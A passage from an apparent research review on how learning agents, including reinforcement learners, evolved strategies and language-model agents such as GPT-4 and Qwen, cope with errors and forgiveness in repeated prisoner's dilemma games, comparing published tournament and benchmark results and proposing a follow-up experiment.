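Geng and colleagues started 100 pairs of learners from always defect, and the learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift. They had a discount factor of 0.999 and updated in batches of 64 rounds. Fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so they were about eight times as large as with batches of 4,096. However, the share of random moves fell from 100 to 1 per cent during training, so these runs don't separate the effect of small samples from that of early exploration. In a separate test that varied only the batch size, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner, but the game was a one-round stag hunt.

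Limited experience can also help players escape from defection by misleading them about situations they haven't seen. Kim and colleagues modelled newcomers who watch a population play before choosing their own strategy. Mistakes in the model are so rare that newcomers never see how anyone responds to one. If everyone always defects, a newcomer sees only mutual defection and can't tell whether the players are following Always Defect, Grim, or [0, 1, 1, 0], which cooperates only after one player has exploited the other.

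A newcomer who thinks these three strategies are equally likely gets the highest expected payoff from win-stay, lose-shift if the cost of cooperation, c, is below 16/33. If all newcomers reason this way, the population leaves mutual defection. In a population that already plays win-stay, lose-shift, newcomers see almost only cooperation and can't tell the strategy from always cooperate or from [1, 1, 1, 0]. They still choose win-stay, lose-shift if c is below 2/9.

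Economists call such a state a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone responds as well as possible to their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs, although they may be wrong about situations that never arise. The learner that played grim at a discount factor of 0.2 was in a similar position because it could not correct its low estimate for defecting. In Kim and colleagues' model, however, the mistaken belief leads to more cooperation. If newcomers could watch long enough to see many errors, they would recognise that the defectors always defect, and defecting would be their best reply.

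These results concern agents that learn or choose a definite move for each situation. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues had agents choose among 100 complete strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperates or defects. The agents first favoured a strategy close to always defecting, then one close to tit-for-tat, and then a generous version of tit-for-tat that cooperated after 24 per cent of defections. After that they cycled among generous tit-for-tat, near-unconditional cooperation and a strategy close to the opposite of tit-for-tat, while the cooperation rate stayed close to 100 per cent.

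Even the four most extreme strategies in the set departed from their rule 1 per cent of the time, which has the same effect as a small error rate. The agents were rewarded according to each strategy's long-run payoff against the current population, so the reward included the benefit of ending feuds. Learners can therefore learn to be generous if they compare whole strategies instead of single moves.

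### Breeding strategies for noisy tournaments

Harper and colleagues also trained whole strategies, some of them with errors. They call their method reinforcement learning, but instead of Q-learning they used an evolutionary algorithm for most of the strategies and a particle swarm for one type. The evolutionary algorithm started with 40 candidates, had each play many matches, kept the ten best, and filled the remaining places with mutated and recombined versions of them. It repeated this for 500 generations by default. The particle swarm moved candidate settings towards the best ones found so far.

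Both methods keep or discard a candidate based on its average score over whole matches, without estimating the value of any single move. A part of a strategy that is never used can therefore stay in it untested. Each of the two 16-state machines illustrated in the paper has two such unused states.

They trained five types of strategy.

| Type | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | Has a fixed response to each combination of recent moves, and usually the partner's opening moves too |
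| Gambler | Uses the same kind of table, but with probabilities of cooperating |
| Neural network | Combines recent moves, opening moves, the round number and total counts of cooperation and defection |
| Finite state machine | Moves between internal states according to the partner's last move |
| Hidden Markov model | Also has internal states, but moves and changes state at random with learned probabilities |

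The training partners came from a library of more than 170 strategies. In the final tournaments, 176 strategies played 200-round matches for the usual payoffs, and the experimenters repeated each tournament 50,000 times. One tournament had no errors, and in the other, each move had a 0.05 probability of being flipped. The next table gives the median score per round, with the rank in brackets. A dash means the strategy finished outside the top 15.

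| Trained strategy | Errors in training | Tournament without errors | Tournament with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, two rounds | None | 2.956 (1st) | – |
| Hidden Markov model | None | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) |
| 16-state machine | None | 2.953 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Gambler, two rounds | None | 2.940 (4th) | – |
| Gambler, two rounds | 5% | – | 2.371 (11th) |
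| Gambler, one round plus opening | None | 2.912 (6th) | – |
| Gambler, one round only | None | 2.901 (10th) | – |
| Five-node neural network | None | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Five-node neural network | 5% | 2.865 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| Second neural network | None | 2.908 (9th) | 2.366 (13th) |
| Four-state machine | None | 2.910 (8th) | 2.393 (5th) |

The effect of training with errors is clearest in the 16-state machine and the five-node network, because each has one version trained with errors and one trained without. The machine trained with errors scored 0.14 points a round more in the noisy tournament than the one trained without them, and 0.03 less in the error-free tournament. For the network, the gain was 0.12 and the loss 0.05. Only the Derived Belief Strategy did better in the noisy tournament, scoring 2.573.

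Training with errors helped the two-round Gambler less. The Gambler gained at least 0.03 points with errors, lost at least 0.10 without them, and still finished behind Spiteful tit-for-tat, an untrained strategy. Harper and colleagues think that two rounds of moves give too little information when errors are common, because a defection in such a short record could be an accident, a punishment or a test of the partner's tolerance. The neural network can also use how often the partner has defected in the whole match. This may be why the two-round lookup table came first without errors but missed the top 15 with them.

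The number of opponents each program outscored hints that training with errors made the programs more forgiving. In the noisy tournament, the network trained without errors outscored about 138 of its 175 opponents, while the version trained with errors outscored only 75 but earned more points. For the two versions of the 16-state machine, the figures were 103 and 89. A program that lets some defections pass would show this pattern, because it loses a little to many partners but avoids feuds that lose many points. This evidence is indirect, since the tournament tables don't show how often each program cooperated after being exploited.

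Some of the programs trained without errors also did well in the noisy tournament, taking fourth to sixth place. Many of their training partners defected on purpose, so the programs had practice with what follows a defection even though no moves were flipped in training. A varied set of partners can therefore provide some of the experience that errors provide in self-play.

Training with errors doesn't guarantee forgiveness. When Harper and colleagues restricted the lookup table to the last round, training produced the grim strategy. The one-round Gambler learned to cooperate with probabilities of roughly [1, 0.52, 0, 0.12]. It cooperates about half the time after being exploited, but it always defects again after exploiting a cooperator, and it rarely cooperates after mutual defection.

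The Markov chain from the earlier sections shows that this works badly in self-play. After one accidental defection, two copies take about 101 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. They can return only from mutual defection, and from there the probability that both cooperate in the same round is just 1.5 per cent. At a 1 per cent error rate, they cooperate 49 per cent of the time and average 2.09 points, which is less than two tit-for-tat players average. The strategy still came tenth in the error-free tournament, because it had trained to score well against the library and games against a copy of itself contributed almost nothing to its score.

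### Other error rates and other partners

Harper and colleagues' results show that training at a 5 per cent error rate lowers performance only slightly when there are no errors. They don't show how the same programs would do at 1 or 20 per cent. We can't assume the programs would do well at rates between 0 and 5 per cent, since the Derived Belief Strategy wins at 5 per cent but, according to the paper, not at 1 per cent. Harper and colleagues suggest further study of strategies trained at various noise levels.

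Two programs trained for noisy play came second and third in the random tournaments by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, which provides some of the missing evidence. But the ranking combines all error rates up to 10 per cent, so a program could do well overall and still do poorly at some of those rates.

Both studies also drew their test opponents from the software library that supplied the training partners. Most of the programs were trained on an earlier version that lacked the Derived Belief Strategy and several others, but they still mostly met strategies they had trained against, or close relatives of them. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. The deep-learning agents in Coins and Pong don't show how learned rules would do against unfamiliar opponents, because people wrote those agents' rules for punishing and forgiving.

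For simpler learners, whether robustness carries over to a new error rate also depends on whether they keep learning after training. Under the conditions above, win-stay, lose-shift in Usui and Ueda's game with a discount factor of 0.9 is a best reply to itself at a 1 per cent error rate but not above about 8 per cent. A pair trained at 1 per cent and then frozen would keep using it at 10 per cent and would still recover from accidents. If the pair went on training at 10 per cent, each learner would find that defecting brought a higher reward, and cooperation could break down.

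A change of partner can do more damage than a change in the error rate. Suppose Alice has learned win-stay, lose-shift in self-play, where it repairs an accident within two rounds, and then meets Bob, who plays tit-for-tat. Alice defects by accident and scores 5, so she defects again while Bob retaliates. After this mutual defection, Alice switches to cooperation, but Bob copies her last defection. She then switches back to defecting just as he returns to cooperation. The same three rounds repeat, and each player averages 2 points a round.

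Only another error can end the cycle, and at a 1 per cent error rate that takes about 150 rounds on average. In the long run, with the usual payoffs, each player averages about 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. Neither player's strategy is grim. Alice's training taught her to recover from errors, but only with a partner who recovers in the same way.

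## Both kinds of agent on the same test

A reinforcement learner can repair cooperation with its training partner and still fail with a stranger, so a useful test should include partners it has never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides a collection of over 50 multi-player games for this purpose. Researchers may train their agents on a game for as long as they like, but not with the test partners. Both reinforcement learners and language-model agents have played one of the games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some partners defect by accident.

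### A prisoner's dilemma on a map

Two players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperating, and red ones, which stand for defecting. Each player starts the round with one resource of each colour. When one fires a beam at the other, the round ends and both receive points. The share of green in a player's collection works like a probability of cooperating, and the points are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, weighted by both players' shares.

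Suppose Alice and Bob each collect five green resources. Each then holds six green and one red, and gets 2.84 points. If Alice collects five red ones instead, she gets 4.16 and Bob gets 0.59. If both collect red, each gets 1.41.

Neither player can see what the other holds, so Alice has to infer Bob's move from her score or from watching him collect. After collecting five green resources, she can easily tell a score of 2.84 from one of 0.59. If both players had collected only one resource, her two possible scores would be 2.56 and 1.44, which are easier to confuse. The game can therefore produce misperceptions without anyone adding them.

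In one of the ten test scenarios, the partner plays tit-for-tat. In another, it does the same but occasionally defects when it should cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues warn that a strict tit-for-tat player would fall into alternating retaliation with this partner, which forgiveness can end. In two further scenarios, the partner defects until the other player punishes it, then switches to exact or noisy tit-for-tat. The scenario descriptions give no error rate.

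The next table shows how much forgiveness should help. It gives calculated long-run averages for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when the player makes no errors and its tit-for-tat partner has a 10 per cent error rate.

| Player's strategy | Partner's errors only replace cooperation | Partner's errors go both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.54 | 2.61 |
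| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.40 |

If errors can only turn cooperation into defection, as the scenario description implies, a second error while two strict tit-for-tat players are alternating leads to mutual defection, which is worse than alternating. It never ends, because neither player ever cooperates by accident. The decline takes time, and tit-for-tat still averages about 1.8 points per round over the first 50 rounds.

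### A language-model agent that tests its guesses

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to this game. A program turns the map image into text listing the coordinates of players and resources. GPT-4 chooses what to collect and where to go, and a pathfinding program works out the individual steps.

After each round, GPT-4 estimates what its partner played from its own collection and score. It then writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy, predicts the partner's next move and decides how to respond. The system keeps up to five earlier hypotheses and has GPT-4 make a prediction from each. Every hypothesis has a value V, which starts at zero and changes after each prediction:

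V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. This takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76.

If an accidental defection makes a prediction wrong, even a hypothesis with the highest possible value of 1 drops to 0.4 and needs two correct predictions to get back above 0.7. Until then, the agent by default acts on its newest hypothesis, which GPT-4 wrote just after seeing the defection. The Derived Belief Strategy, by contrast, keeps relying on a firm rule through several violations. Any leniency in Hypothetical Minds has to come from how GPT-4 words the new hypothesis or chooses a response.

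GPT-4's prompt includes an explanation of the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its reward over the whole episode, but no warning that moves can go wrong.

### Scores against ten partners

Cross and colleagues also tested three simpler language-model agents. ReAct reasons in writing before it acts, Reflexion also reviews each completed plan, and PlanReAct makes a broad plan before choosing its actions. The two reinforcement learners were PPO and OPRE. PPO is a standard method, which Cross and colleagues trained for 100 million steps. OPRE chooses among learned plans in response to its partner's behaviour. They took its results from Agapiou and colleagues, who had trained it for a billion steps.

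The table shows average points per episode. Each language-model agent played five episodes per scenario.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | ReAct | Reflexion | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either a cooperator or a defector | 40.6 | 37.0 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 20.7 | 67.2 |
| Cooperator | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Defector | 21.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
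| Grim | 31.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Grim after two defections | 27.8 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 16.5 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| Defector that turns to tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 8.1 | 38.7 |
| Defector that turns to noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 46.7 |

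Hypothetical Minds beat the other language-model agents in all four scenarios with tit-for-tat. PlanReAct is the best comparison, because it lacks only the module that forms and tests hypotheses. That module seems to add about 10 points with exact tit-for-tat and 5 with the noisy version. According to Cross and colleagues, Hypothetical Minds cooperated more consistently and forgave some defections, while the simpler agents kept falling into alternating retaliation.

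The paper also claims the top score of all agents against noisy tit-for-tat, but OPRE scores higher in its own table, 47.8 to 46.7. The difference is well within the margin of error. Despite this near tie, OPRE's other scores suggest that a reinforcement learner and a prompted model are far from equally good at dealing with accidents.

OPRE's scores are almost exactly what a player would get by always defecting. With five red resources per round, a defector gets 4.16 points per round from a cooperator, so OPRE's 102.5 would take about 25 rounds. In that many rounds, a permanent defector would get 34.7 points from another defector (OPRE got 34.5), 37.4 from grim (OPRE got 36.3) and 37.4 from tit-for-tat (OPRE got the same). Steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned OPRE about 70.

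OPRE probably had no cooperation to repair. It scored 10 points more against noisy tit-for-tat than against exact tit-for-tat, presumably because the noisy partner sometimes cooperated by mistake. About one such mistake in six rounds would account for the gain. The scenario description mentions only accidental defections, but those wouldn't help a permanent defector, so the partner probably makes both kinds of error. ReAct and Reflexion also scored about 6 points more with the noisy partner, which would make sense if they were often stuck in mutual retaliation that an accidental cooperation could interrupt. Hypothetical Minds had the most cooperation to lose and was the only agent that clearly lost points to the noise.

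OPRE's training may explain why it defected. Agapiou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, and rounds between trained agents come roughly 40 steps apart, so the next round's payoff counts for about two thirds as much as the present one's. With five resources per round, a single defection against tit-for-tat is profitable unless the next round counts for at least 59 per cent as much as the present one. Two thirds is not far above that threshold, so the incentive to cooperate was weak. OPRE also trained with other learners, and their behaviour may have given it little incentive to cooperate.

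Other reinforcement learners might have made a better comparison. Agapiou and colleagues also trained agents that shared their rewards and report that these did best in the prisoner's dilemma games, but Cross and colleagues didn't include them.

### What the two kinds of agent had in common

The agents faced the same partners, map and payoffs, but they had different information and practice. OPRE saw the map as an image and had to learn what the colours meant and how to move. GPT-4 read a list of labelled coordinates, and its prompt included the rules, a suggested number of resources to collect and the fact that the partner would collect only one colour at a time. GPT-4 had no practice at the game but could adapt to a partner during an episode.

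The scores depend on speed as well as strategy. If Hypothetical Minds always cooperated with tit-for-tat, its 52.5 points would correspond to about 18 rounds, compared with 25 for OPRE. Cross and colleagues note that Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map to fetch resources when there were some near its starting point. A slow agent that forgives can therefore score the same as a fast one that never does. The share of cooperative moves after an accident, or the number of rounds before cooperation resumed, would distinguish the two, but the paper reports neither.

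These results are also old, so they are weak evidence about how current models would do in the same game. The language-model scores date from 2024 and come from a preview version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. The OPRE scores date from 2022.

### Training a language model on the game

An experimenter can prompt a language model and also train it by reinforcement, instead of comparing two very different systems. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs and lasted ten rounds. They labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

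In ordinary multi-agent training, two copies of a model played each other, and each learned from its own points. Qwen cooperated some of the time at first but ended up defecting in every round. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did the same.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account that the partner is also learning. A move's advantage is how many more points a player went on to score after it than players scored from the same point in comparable games. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage to the player is positive. Advantage Alignment also considers the partner's advantage. For Alice, the credit for a move in round t is

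A(t) + βγ · B(t) · S(t),

where A(t) and B(t) are Alice's and Bob's advantages, S(t) is the sum of Alice's earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

In an invented example, cooperating has an advantage of −1 point for Alice and 3 points for Bob. The experiment used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma, which multiply to 0.45. If things have been going well for Alice and S(t) is 2, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes cooperation more likely. If things have been going badly and S(t) is −2, the credit is −3.7, and training makes cooperation less likely. The method therefore rewards Alice for helping a partner who has been good for her and for withholding help from one who hasn't. This gives a partner who learns from its rewards a reason to cooperate.

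With this method, two copies of Qwen averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the maximum of 3. Without the extra term, they averaged 1. The trained agent also cooperated with a constant cooperator and defected against a constant defector after losing the first round. Over ten rounds against the defector, the agent averages 0.9 points a round and the defector averages 1.4.

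The paper gives more detailed figures for two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, players bid for items that are often worth more to one player than to the other. Cooperating means leaving an item to the player who values it more. Trust-and-Split adds private valuations and a message before each bid. The table shows both players' average points per round, with the first-named player's score first.

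| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents lost little to defectors, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators. The averages don't show that two of the eight training runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, in Trust-and-Split, its outputs became malformed in all three runs.

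They also gave untrained Qwen a few sentences of instructions to play tit-for-tat exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest game, it played much like tit-for-tat, which was roughly the strategy the other Qwen had learned through training. The corresponding prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

### Would the trained model recover from an accident?

The paper describes no test with flipped or misread moves, but one sample game hints at how the trained agent, Alice, might respond to them. Alice defects in round three after Bob defects, then cooperates in rounds four and five once Bob has cooperated again. These moves fit tit-for-tat and Forgiver, but not grim or win-stay, lose-shift, which would both have kept defecting.

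This recovery was possible because Bob cooperated during Alice's punishment and did not retaliate afterward. A copy of Alice might have punished her in return, starting the alternation that two tit-for-tat players or two Forgivers get stuck in. An average of 2.96 without errors is therefore very weak evidence of how self-play would go after an accident.

The agents did get some practice with unexpected defections during training. Qwen chose its moves at temperature 1, so a usually cooperative copy would sometimes defect. These defections became rarer as the copies became more likely to cooperate, and the paper doesn't report how the other copy responded to them.

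### The missing experiment

The next table sorts the evidence by kind of agent, kind of error, and whether the agent's prompt or training gave it reason to expect errors. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

| Agent | Errors expected | Execution errors | Misperceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | No | Partial: noisy partner (Cross and colleagues), random defector (Chojnacki) | – |
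| Prompted language model | Yes | Partial: one scripted defection (Akata and colleagues) | – |
| Language model trained by reinforcement | No | – | – |
| Language model trained by reinforcement | Yes | – | – |
| Other trained agent | No | Noisy tournaments (Harper and colleagues), noisy partner (OPRE) | – |
| Other trained agent | Yes | Noisy tournaments (Harper and colleagues), grim partner with errors (Usui and Ueda) | Partial: genetic algorithm with both kinds of error (Ioannou) |

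The flipped-move matches by Willis and colleagues don't fit in the table, because programs written in advance chose the moves. The blog post *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice* gives too little detail for us to place it. Even the studies in the table are hard to compare, since almost every one used different partners and a different measure of success.

Piche and colleagues' setup could fill most of the gaps with a single model. An experimenter could train one version of Qwen without errors, one with flipped moves and one with misreported moves, and compare them with untrained Qwen, with and without a warning in the prompt. Each training run of the prisoner's dilemma takes about six hours on one high-end graphics processor, so eight runs of each trained version would take about 144 hours. The prompt would have to leave out the scores when moves are misreported.

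Random errors would make training less stable, because bad luck can follow a good move. Piche and colleagues deal with a similar problem in the bargaining games by comparing only games that share the same random events. Random errors could be handled the same way, by comparing only games that have the same errors.

A simple test could have two copies of an agent play ten rounds, with the experimenter flipping one player's move in round five. If both had been cooperating until then, the average payoff would be 2.90 points with contrite tit-for-tat, 2.75 with win-stay, lose-shift, 2.70 with tit-for-tat and 1.95 with grim. To tell win-stay, lose-shift from tit-for-tat, the experimenter would need to look at the moves as well as the scores, or let the games run longer, because their payoffs are so close.

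Longer games would also help during training. With an error rate of 1 per cent, only about 18 per cent of ten-round games contain an error, and an accident in the last round leaves no time to practise recovering from it.
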